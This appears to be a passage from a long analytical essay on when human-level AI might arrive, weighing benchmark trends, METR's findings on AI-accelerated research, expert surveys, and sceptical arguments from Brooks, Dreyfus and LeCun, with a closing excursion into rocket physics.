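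The proof shows that AI can do more than repeat what is in its training data, because no proof existed for it to repeat. It is weaker evidence of how independently AI can work, because Alpöge guided the approach, although he has said that Claude was far ahead of him by the end. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check each step and a model can try again until the proof is right, and few jobs offer such fast or reliable feedback.

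Combining the best results of different systems would also exaggerate what any one of them can do. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven, came within days of Brockman's statement. But AGI Society points out that an internal model more capable than Astra produced the solution, so it is weak evidence that Astra is AGI.

### Progress has sped up

The argument for early dates also depends on how fast AI is improving, since steady progress might still take decades to reach human level. The research group Epoch AI tracks this rate with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A statistical model estimates the benchmarks' difficulty and the AI systems' ability together, so Epoch can compare systems that took different tests. The best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before,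 and the growth of METR's time horizons sped up by about 40% later in 2024. In another analysis, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined.

Epoch links the change to reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Companies train them by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to a correct result. This works best in mathematics and programming, which feature heavily in all three measures that sped up. The agreement among these measures is therefore weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

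Epoch reported in September 2026 that the best ECI score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored about 154 a year earlier, which suggests a gain of about 20 points in twelve months. But the estimate for Gemini 3 Pro alone has a margin of error of several points, so one record doesn't establish that progress has sped up again. The index also doesn't define any score as human level, so anyone who extends the trend to 200 still has to argue separately that a system with that score could do everything people can.

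Pretraining loss seems to show a second and much sharper acceleration. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026 OpenAI published this figure, as log-perplexity, for 13 models, measured on a sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity itself fell about 2% a year at first and about 14% a year later. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options among which the model is choosing at each step.)

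A less dramatic explanation, given by gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years before the break. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research and many new chips all at once. The resulting fall would look like acceleration on a chart but would slow again once the company had caught up. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but concedes that it is possible, since OpenAI had only a small amount of unseen text to test on.

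Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool. The capability indices have so far not shown the same break as the loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use long outputs (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). A model that predicts each word better may not improve as much when it reasons over thousands of words.

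The acceleration in 2024 is therefore well supported, but a further acceleration in 2026 remains uncertain. A forecast of human-level AI within a few years depends only on the faster pace since 2024 continuing. Forecasts of a year or two usually assume that the pace will keep increasing, and the main reason to expect that is AI's contribution to AI research.

### AI does part of AI research

In autumn 2026 METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with access to internal information. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from growing. Mowshowitz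 calculates that, on a naive extrapolation, it may be less than a year until full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI, which then does the same, with little or no human help.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep information from other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

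The published data could also mean that Anthropic simply got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist raised this possibility in response to the report, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and AI agents were still too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's scores didn't begin to rise about twice as fast until late 2025. If AI agents' help with research were driving the second increase, one might expect the industry as a whole to have sped up twice, to four times the original rate, but each company sped up only once.

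Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which produces more capable AI. Someone who doubts that AI labour caused the recent speed-up has to conclude that AI has become easier to improve than expected, which strengthens the link from research effort to more capable AI. Davidson argues that, whether or not AI labour caused the speed-up, progress is faster than he had thought and full automation of AI research is closer.

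Davidson is less sure that the loop will keep accelerating. Researchers need chips to run experiments, so if a laboratory had a million AI researchers and no additional chips, most of them might have to wait. He thinks a doubling of speed without a shortage of computing power refutes the economists who expected such a shortage to limit progress almost at once. It doesn't rule out a later limit, which he always thought more plausible.

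### Whether the remaining gaps will close

The conclusion depends most on the final inference, that the abilities that have not improved will improve as the others have. Computing power and time horizons could keep growing, and research could keep getting faster, while AI remained poor at some things people do every day, as GPT-5 remained poor at long-term memory storage.

METR's November update includes direct evidence of such a gap. METR asked models to design new AI tests for its researchers, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Newsroom America attributes the difference to training, since reinforcement learning needs a clear and fairly quick signal of success. A proof checker provides that signal, but it may take years to learn whether a new research direction was a good choice. Paid work can be difficult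 for similar reasons, and Claude Fable 5.2 still failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

A common reply is that AI systems will do the research needed to fix these weaknesses. This is partly circular, because designing a good test and choosing a direction are a large part of research. AI that can't do these things may greatly speed up the people who can, as it seems to have done at Anthropic, but it can't yet replace them.

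Supporters have a better reply, which is that past predictions of an AI plateau have failed. Mowshowitz notes that, in OpenAI's own data, pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Reinforcement learning and reasoning models kept abilities rising during that time, which someone tracking only pretraining would not have expected, and then pretraining began to improve again. Supporters expect companies to find a way past the next obstacle too, even if nobody can say in advance what it will be. This record makes a general halt look unlikely, but it is weaker evidence about any particular gap, because progress in one area can continue for years without closing a gap in another.

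Accurate forecasts of test scores don't settle whether human-level AI is close either. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a contest in which participants predicted how AI would do on several benchmarks in 2025. Their median date for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030, and their combined benchmark forecasts were about right. The organisers comment that, taken naively, this would put AI roughly on course for 2030. But the participants who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it sooner. Both groups expected similar scores for the next year but disagreed about what AI would still lack once it had reached them.

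## The case that human-level AI is decades away

The typical AI researcher surveyed expects human-level AI to take decades. In the 2023 round of ESPAI and in LEAP's latest forecast, the median date is close to 2050, about 24 years after the respondents answered. Such dates are consistent with the speed of progress described in the last section, because the arrival time also depends on how much human work AI has yet to attempt.

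### What researchers have answered since 2012

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll conducted in 2012 and 2013 of four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, people at two meetings on AGI, members of the Greek AI association and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people contacted, 170 replied. Their median dates were 2022 for a 10% chance of human-level AI, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. The AGI group replied far more often than the others (65%, against 10% of the Greek members) and gave the earliest median date for a 50% chance, 2040. The other groups' medians were 2048, 2050 and 2050, so the overall median depends a good deal on who answered.

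In the first ESPAI survey, in 2016, the combined forecast of 352 researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. In 2022, the combined forecast of 738 researchers put that date at 2060, or 2059 in the preliminary figures AI Impacts published in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). The date hardly moved, even though GPT-3 and the first good image generators came out between the two surveys.

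Grace and colleagues ran the next round from 5 to 24 October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. The forecast date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved to 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous round, and the date for a 10% chance moved from 2029 to 2027. Both rounds used the same HLMI question, and the change was too large to put down to chance. Of the 2,778 respondents, 1,714 answered that question. Those who answered about full automation of labour instead gave a much later 50% date, 2116.

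The 2023 round drew respondents from six publication venues and the 2022 round from only two, so a change in the sample could have produced the difference in results. But 58% of the 2023 respondents had published at the original two conferences, and their opinions were very similar to those of the other respondents.

The 85% who did not reply are a bigger worry. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods says the organisers tried to limit the problem by paying respondents, sending many reminders and looking up details of people who had not answered to see how they differed. Women responded at about two thirds of the average rate, but they were only about a tenth of the population. People who had taken their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate and expected HLMI sooner, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. Only 7.6% of respondents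 had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so enthusiasts did not dominate the sample. These checks can't detect every bias, because two researchers of the same sex, country and seniority may hold opposite views about AI, and one of them may ignore the invitation for that reason.

The forecasts for individual tasks are harder to reconcile with the 13-year shift. Grace and colleagues asked about the same 32 tasks in 2022 and 2023, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, and the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average. Compared with 2016, the dates for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later, even though the date for HLMI, which requires all of them, had moved earlier. Respondents evidently did not base their HLMI date on their dates for individual tasks. ChatGPT may have changed their overall impression of the field much more than their view of any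 single task.

All these answers predate reasoning models and useful AI agents. AI Impacts has since run a 2024 round, and its announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". That suggests the estimates have moved earlier again, but even those answers are now about two years old.

| Survey | Standard AI must meet | 50% date | Years ahead |
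|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2040 | about 27 |
| ESPAI, 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 | 45 |
| ESPAI, 2022 | As in 2016 | 2060 | 38 |
| ESPAI, 2023 | As in 2016 | 2047 | 24 |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | The 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 |

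Sarma and colleagues see a consistent shift towards earlier estimates in this history. The ESPAI rounds do show this shift, but the first poll gave an earlier date than any of them, probably because it used a looser standard and included many AGI enthusiasts. Müller and Bostrom say, less flatteringly, that predictions of human-level AI tend to be about 25 years ahead whenever one asks. Three of the five rows fit this pattern. If the predicted date stays equally far away as the years pass, forecasters may be expressing a feeling that the goal is distant but within a career, rather than estimating the work left to do.

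### The current expert forecast

The most recent of these forecasts comes from LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, reported by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median estimates were a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

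Multiplying the two stages puts the experts' overall chances at about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because they multiply medians of separate answers. On a straight line between the last two, the chance passes 50% in about 2057. The usual headline that experts expect AGI by 2050 therefore overstates their confidence. But they don't rule out AGI arriving soon either, since they give it a 20% chance by 2039.

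Some of the distance may come from the event the institute chose. AGI has to be on sale and not too costly to run, and most of a panel that includes economists and policy researchers has to agree that it has arrived. A laboratory could have such a system for some time before it met all these conditions. But excluding physical work makes the institute's event easier to reach than the ESPAI standard, which also requires a machine to be able to wire a house.

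The experts' long-range forecast fits their other answers. Among those who also took part in 2025, the share who thought AI would most probably have the impact of a "technology of the century", like electricity, by 2040 rose from 38% to 53%. Most of them therefore expect AI to be very important but not to replace people in general. They answered before GPT-6 Astra and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and they have been too cautious in the past. In an earlier wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, they expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems.

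### Calculations that lead to a late date

Extrapolating from past progress can put human-level AI decades away. Grace and colleagues asked their 2023 respondents a version of Hanson's question, which was what fraction of the way to human level their own area had come since they began working in it. At a constant pace, the median answer implied 19 more years, close to the 24 years the researchers gave when asked directly for a date. But this calculation does not account for acceleration, and 60% of the respondents said their area had moved faster in the second half of their time there, while 17% said the first half.

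Grace and colleagues list the median dates from several formal models, which don't rely on researchers' impressions of progress. One, known as biological anchors, uses the human brain and its evolution to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a human-level system, and then estimates when somebody could afford that much. Its median was 2052. A model based on copying a human brain in software gave 2064, and one based on how often researchers reach other ambitious goals gave a date after 2100.

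The reasoning behind that last model is easiest to see in Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. If people have tried for *n* years without success, the rule gives a probability of *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1) that they will succeed within the next *m* years. Researchers have pursued human-level AI since about 1956, so *n* is 70, and the probability reaches 50% after another 71 years, in 2097. The rule would give the same answer if AI had made no progress since 1956. It is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else about the subject, but current systems provide much other evidence, and the dispute is mostly about how to interpret that evidence.

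Only a few people in the AI industry argue that human-level AI is decades away. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* names Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, as someone who has publicly argued for timelines of several decades.

### Work that no test covers

Second Thoughts' late 2024 essay *AI is Racing Forward* accepts that AI is improving astonishingly quickly but argues that this does not mean AGI is near. It compares AI to a speedboat that has set out across the Pacific. Anyone who considers only the boat's speed, and not the distance, will expect to land much too soon.

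The argument that AI is still far from human-level intelligence is based on how people test it. A task makes a good test if it needs little outside context and has clear right and wrong answers. Those are also the easiest tasks to train a model on, so the tests measure AI where it is strongest. An examiner can give a model the bar exam in an afternoon, but practising law means dealing with a client who leaves things out, an opponent who reacts and a case that changes over two years. Other work isn't tested at all, so AI's failures at it go unrecorded. Second Thoughts lists examples that nobody would then have thought of giving to an AI, such as managing a class of eight-year-olds, sorting out a team that is performing badly or writing a tightly plotted novel.

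Suppose a robot wins Olympic gold in downhill skiing, gymnastics, swimming and climbing by following plans made in advance. It has no idea how to react to another player, but nobody has noticed because it has never entered an event that requires reacting to an opponent or a teammate. People who saw only its wins might think it was about to win everything.

The essay adds that solving one problem tends to reveal the next. Models before o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, could not sustain a long chain of reasoning, and fixing that took a new training method, not larger models. If several more such discoveries are needed, researchers may be unable to name the missing abilities until they have reached the limits of the present ones. People who expect human-level AI to take decades are therefore unmoved when asked to say exactly what AI will still be unable to do in five years.

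One reader commented below the essay that many of these examples show a lack of access rather than a lack of intelligence. An AI with a team's email and chat history might diagnose the team's troubles at least as well as an average manager. The objection is reasonable, since some of what looked like missing ability in 2024 was missing software around the model. It is less convincing for the example of writing a novel, which a model can attempt without any such access.

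The argument also has an inherent weakness, because tasks that nobody has tested could equally turn out to be easy or hard for AI. Not knowing how far AI has left to go justifies a wide range of dates, but putting the middle of that range at 2050 rather than 2032 requires further evidence.

### Reliability over long projects

Unreliability might be that evidence, because small errors add up over a long project. A system that gets each step right 98% of the time would seem nearly perfect to an employer who watched it do any single step, but if it can't repair its mistakes, it will complete a fifty-step project only 36% of the time.

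METR's time horizons show how much the required success rate matters. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but when LEAP's spring survey opened two months after its release, the longest horizon of any model at 80% was an hour and a half. Raising the required rate from 50% to 80% therefore shortened Opus 4.6's horizon by a factor of at least eight. If its failures came at a steady rate per hour of work, its 80% horizon would have been nearly four hours, so it evidently fails at some quite short tasks too.

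However, these figures support the case for decades less than they appear to. A factor of eight is three doublings, which take about 13 months at the recent rate of one every 129 days. Many jobs require better than 80% reliability, so a stricter target would be 99% success on tasks that take a full working day. If the failure rate is constant throughout a task, an 80% horizon of 90 minutes corresponds to a 99% horizon of about four minutes. Getting from four minutes to eight hours takes seven doublings, or two and a half years at the same rate. Twice as many doublings would take five years. For the wait to last until 2050, either the trend has to slow down sharply or most human work has to be unlike the software tasks that METR uses.

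### Freelance projects and software releases

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests whether AI agents can do work that people pay for. It gives them real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects, when leading models were already doing very well on exams. One would expect such a gap from the argument about untested work.

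Thirteen months later the best score was 41.3%, which Anthropic (2026) reported for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21% in the same comparison.

Supporters of late dates can point out that the best agent still fails at nearly six projects in ten, a rate that clients would not accept from a freelancer. Those who favor early dates look at the score's rise, which averaged about three percentage points a month. At that pace the score would reach 100% in mid-2028, though progress on such tests usually slows towards the end because the hardest projects are left until last.

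The rise is the more informative of the two facts. The score went up sixteenfold as models improved on benchmarks, which suggests that good test results have more than a little to do with paid work. But the index doesn't show how far the improvement extends to other kinds of work. Freelance projects are more like exams than most jobs are, because they come with a written brief and end with something the client can inspect. Someone running a department has no brief, and it may take years to tell whether they did it well.

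When AI speeds up one part of a larger job, such as coding in software development, final output can rise much less. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

Both figures can be true. An increase of 180% means that developers produce code 2.8 times as fast. If releases rise by 30% and everything else that goes into a release takes as long as before, then writing code must have been about 36% of the original work. The rest is deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and dealing with users. On these numbers, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%. The parts of a job that AI does not speed up soon determine how fast the whole job goes, and the argument for late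 dates applies the same reasoning on a larger scale.

This evidence is weaker on when AI will be *able* to do the whole job. Teams may not yet have reorganised their work around the new tools, or there may be little demand for more software, as the flat downloads suggest. Surveys such as ESPAI tell respondents to consider what is feasible and ignore adoption. The remaining 64% of the work could shrink, since companies are also training models to review and test code.

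### Whether AI can shorten the journey

If AI takes over AI research, the remaining distance to human-level AI may matter much less, because progress will keep accelerating. Second Thoughts doubted in 2024 that this would happen soon. It argued that AI could not lead its own improvement without the creativity and broad competence it lacked, and that humans would first have to make several breakthroughs to provide them.

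Evidence since then has gone against that forecast, at least in part. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed and that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use this estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that the world is five months ahead of AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates AI research in 2027. Many considered that scenario extreme when it appeared. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather give up all its human researchers than its AI ones. Before METR's report, the group member with the earliest forecast had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

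Many surveyed researchers also take the feedback loop seriously. In 2023 the median respondent gave about an even chance that technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years of AI doing nearly all research and development. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to imagine this happening after HLMI, but AI could automate AI research well before then. If so, a respondent who chose 2047 for HLMI on the assumption that people would make all the remaining discoveries would have reason to choose a much earlier year.

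Anyone who still expects human-level AI to take decades must believe that automated researchers would be slow to solve the remaining problems. That is possible. An automated researcher could test a new training method in hours or days, but even a million of them might need a school year to find out whether a machine can teach a class.

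## The case that current methods do not lead there: early aeroplanes and the Moon

Some researchers think that AI built on present principles will never reach human level, however good it becomes at other things. Forecasts that human-level AI is a few years away, and many that it is a few decades away, assume instead that today's AI is an early version of it and that improving the same kind of system will be enough. The researchers who disagree accept that AI is improving and that much of it is useful. The best-known statement of their view compares current AI to an early aeroplane and human-level AI to the Moon.

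### Brooks's comparison

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the comparison in his December 2020 essay *An Analogy For The State Of AI*. He entered the field as a graduate student in 1976, built humanoid robots at MIT and founded several robot companies, one of which has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes.

Brooks's story begins in 1956, the year of the summer workshop that introduced the term "artificial intelligence". In his analogy, the research of the next half-century got people off the ground in hot-air balloons, tethered kites and gliders. All three fly, but a balloon goes where the wind takes it, a kite stays on its rope and a glider has to come down. The expert systems of the 1980s fit this description well. They applied rules written by specialists and worked only on cases those rules covered.

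The next step is powered flight, which needs an engine strong enough for its weight. Brooks thinks deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, solved the equivalent problem around 2010. Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, notes that such networks had existed since the 1970s. They became successful when researchers could combine huge collections of web data with fast parallel chips and better training methods.

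In this analogy, deep learning is an aeroplane and human-level intelligence is on the Moon. Aeroplanes changed war, trade and travel, but they can't reach the Moon. That takes a rocket, which works on a different principle, and AI researchers have yet to invent their equivalent. Nor does anyone know how deep the gravity well is, meaning how much effort it will take to move beyond the field's current position.

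Brooks describes the aeroplane comparison as a more detailed version of an older remark, that building ever longer ladders will not get us to the Moon. The older remark suits a period when AI mostly disappoints, because ladders are a poor way to travel. Aeroplanes are a great engineering success, so the newer version still applies when AI works well and earns a lot of money.

Brooks admits two things that weaken the analogy as evidence. First, he is usually an outlier in surveys of AI experts, since he predicts that human-level AI will take "ten or twenty times longer than the second most pessimistic person surveyed". If that person said 70 years, Brooks would be saying 700 or 1,400. He is uneasy about predictions of two, three or seven decades, so he disagrees with the typical researcher in ESPAI as well as with the heads of the laboratories. Second, he held the belief before he looked for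 an analogy to fit it, so the essay explains his view without giving reasons to hold it.

### The monkey in the tree

Warnings of this kind are almost as old as AI research. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who studied machine translation around 1960, named the first-step fallacy, the mistake of taking an early success as proof that continuing the same way will reach the final goal. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus recalls that his brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this reasoning to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a flight to the Moon.

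The joke works because the monkey in the tree is closer to the Moon than it was on the ground. Anyone measuring its altitude would record steady improvement until it reached the top.

Dreyfus also tried to explain where AI's methods stop working. In a letter to The New York Review of Books in June 1974, he wrote that programs did well when only a few facts could matter and failed when almost anything might. In draughts, for example, the colour and position of a piece count but its temperature does not. To translate "The book is in the pen", however, a program needs the information that a book fits into a playpen and not into a fountain pen, and that in a James Bond film it might be in the fountain pen. Terry Winograd's program could discuss a display of blocks and pyramids, but Eugene Charniak had not managed to write one that understood a single episode of a children's story.

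The philosopher Bernard Williams, whose review of Dreyfus's book had prompted the letter, answered in the same issue. Dreyfus thought that intelligence could not be divided into parts, but Williams saw no convincing reason why a program could not have a fragment of human intelligence. He also asked how an argument about human culture could apply to simpler animals, which behave intelligently too.

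Whether the first-step fallacy applies to AI depends on whether current methods are part of what human-level intelligence requires. A rocket engine fired on a test stand is a large part of what a Moon flight needs, even though it goes nowhere, while a monkey in a tree has none of it. The AI researcher Seymour Papert raised a different objection in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He accused Dreyfus of an "unthinkable fallacy", which is to conclude that no method exists because one cannot imagine it.

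By 2007 Dreyfus was accusing Brooks himself of the first-step fallacy. Brooks had built simple, insect-like robots that reacted directly to their sensors. He and the philosopher Daniel Dennett then tried to build Cog, a humanoid robot that was supposed to talk, handle objects and look after itself. Dreyfus writes that Cog achieved none of its goals and ended up in a museum. Dennett told him that the work had been advancing, but more slowly than expected because of a shortage of graduate students. Dreyfus instead blamed the assumption that human intelligence lies on a continuum with an insect's, so that a slightly more complicated insect counts as progress towards a person. But he credited Brooks with wondering, in 1997, whether researchers "simply do not get it". The essay about aeroplanes raises the same doubt about other people's work.

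Mitchell lists the first-step fallacy first among four that she thinks lead AI researchers to overconfident predictions. She writes that people greeted IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as the first step of a revolution, and said similar things about IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3. She is more cautious than Brooks, however, and treats it as an open question whether more layers and more data could produce real understanding or whether something fundamental is missing.

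She was doubtful because deep-learning systems often learn shortcuts, statistical associations that lead to the right answer for the wrong reason. A system that relies on them does well on questions like those it trained on but makes strange mistakes on others. If the method causes this weakness, the weakness should persist as the systems grow, which can be tested.

### LeCun, Hassabis and the missing ingredient

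Yann LeCun is the most prominent current critic of the main approach. He won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and was chief AI scientist at Meta before leaving to co-found AMI Labs. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence, according to a Fortune report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Luminaries Clash At Davos Over How Close Human-Level Intelligence Really Is*.

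LeCun was blunter in an April talk reported by Brown University (2026). He noted that investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into an industry that counts on language models reaching human-level intelligence, and called the idea that they will "complete BS". He thinks they lack a world model, which predicts what state the world will be in after a given action. A system with a world model can predict the results of several actions and choose the best one before it moves. A language model learns from text that a glass pushed off a table will break, whereas a world model, trained on video and other sensor data, would predict from a camera image where a particular glass will end up if a robot's hand nudges it to the left.

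In French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), Yann LeCun grants that language models can pass the bar exam and write code, but calls them essentially useless on signals such as video or readings from industrial sensors. He thinks this is why nobody can buy a domestic robot. LeCun's company AMI Labs, which aims to build AI that can handle such signals, has raised over $1 billion, so he has a financial stake in his view, as Nvidia's Jensen Huang does in the opposite view.

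LeCun, Brooks and Hassabis all think that present language models are not enough, but they disagree about how long the missing ingredient will take. Brooks expects it to take centuries. LeCun's position does not commit him to a long wait, and Capacity's *Yann LeCun slams AGI hype, says human-level AI is years away* (2026) reports him saying in February that AGI was still years off. Hassabis said at Davos that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI and later gave a 50% chance of reaching it within the decade, according to Slashdot.

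They also disagree about what the ingredient is. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, thinks world models are a reasonable aim but complains that everyone who talks about them means something different. Some people plan to have AI agents learn a world model by playing video games, even though programmers already wrote one into the games as geometry and a little physics.

Brooks is more interested in the basic unit of today's networks, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a fixed range. Researchers had settled on this design by 1960, and neuroscientists have since found that real neurons are far more complicated. Brooks expects several rivals to the design by 2036 but no clear winner. He wants to replace it, though, because training costs billions of dollars and the weights fill more than a terabyte of memory,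 and neither reason shows that the design can't lead to human-level intelligence.

### Brooks's scorecard

Unusually for a commentator on AI, Brooks publishes dated predictions and marks them in public. On 1 January 2018 he made predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In his latest review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, he counts 19 still open, none with a date before 2030. The table gives those most relevant to human-level AI.

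| Prediction from 2018 | Date given | Position in 2026, as he scores it |
|---|---|---|
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Correct: language models, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent with long-term context that does not fall into obvious patterns | In use by 2025 | Too optimistic |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026 | No demonstration yet |
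| An AI system with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |
| A robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 | Open |

Brooks concludes that his predictions held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. He deserves credit for that, especially on cars and robots, where many people in 2018 thought him a pessimist. But most of his predictions have the form "no earlier than", which can fail only if the technology arrives before the stated date. Someone who answered "not before 2100" to everything would also have a good record so far. Brooks has also underestimated fast growth at least once, when he did not foresee that SpaceX's Falcon 9 would go from 46 launches to 582 in eight years.

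The first row of the table matters most for Brooks's analogy. Brooks says he had no idea in 2018 that the next big thing would be language models. But he had predicted something *beyond* deep learning, and by his own description language models are the same kind of network with many more layers. The largest advance since 2018 therefore came from deep learning, the aeroplane engine in his analogy, yet Brooks counted it as a correct prediction of something new.

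The prediction in the last row is the closest he comes to giving a date for human-level AI, and it is surprisingly mild. LEAP's experts together give AGI only about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, so most of them could agree that "not before 2050" is more likely right than wrong. The predictions he scores do not include the much stronger claim that human-level AI will take ten or twenty times longer than other pessimists expect.

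Brooks (2026), in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, argues that a new research idea usually needs 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and that some need far longer. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published the first computational model of a neuron in 1943, and the standard version dates from 1960, but deep networks did not take over image recognition until 2012, and language models followed a decade later. If human-level AI depends on a method that is still only an idea, or that nobody has thought of yet, most of the wait is still ahead.

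When a reader asked below the essay whether these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that this was the mistake of thinking "this time is different". Past cycles support his view if nothing relevant has changed, but AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, which no earlier technology did. Any new method needed for human-level AI may also be further along than it looks. In 2018 Brooks correctly guessed that the next big thing would rest on an already published paper, and the same could be true of the one after that.

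### From the first flight to the Moon

The Wright brothers made the first powered flight on 17 December 1903, and Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969, just over 65 and a half years later. Brooks is right that no amount of work on the Wrights' design would have produced a craft that could reach the Moon.

A propeller pushes air backwards, and the air pushes the aircraft forward with equal force. The thrust equals the mass of air that passes through the propeller each second multiplied by the speed the propeller adds to it. In a vacuum there is no air to push, so the thrust is zero however powerful the engine is. The wings fail for the same reason, because they hold the aircraft up by pushing air down. A petrol engine would also stop, since it needs oxygen to burn its fuel.

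A rocket gets around all this by carrying both its oxygen and the material it throws backwards. The price is weight. Each kilogram of gas that leaves the engine pushes the rest of the rocket forward a little, and the push has more effect as the rocket gets lighter. Adding up all these small gains in speed gives the rocket equation, which Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in Russia in 1903:

Δ*v* = *u* × ln(*M*/*m*)

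Here Δ*v* is the total change in speed the rocket can achieve, *u* is the speed of the exhaust, *M* is the mass at launch and *m* is the mass when the tanks are empty. Getting from the ground into a low orbit takes roughly 9.4 km/s, including losses to gravity and air resistance, and leaving that orbit for the Moon takes another 3.1 km/s, for a total of 12.5 km/s. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s. Dividing 12.5 by 4.4 gives 2.84, and *e* raised to the power 2.84 is about 17. The rocket must therefore weigh about 17 times as much at launch as it does when its tanks are empty, so about 94% of its launch mass must be fuel and oxygen.

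The ratio grows very quickly with the depth of the gravity well. Landing on the Moon and coming home takes perhaps 5.5 km/s more, which raises the ratio from 17 to about 60. A fuel with half the exhaust speed would square the ratio for the outward trip, from 17 to nearly 300. Engineers made the journey possible by building rockets with several stages and dropping each stage as it emptied.

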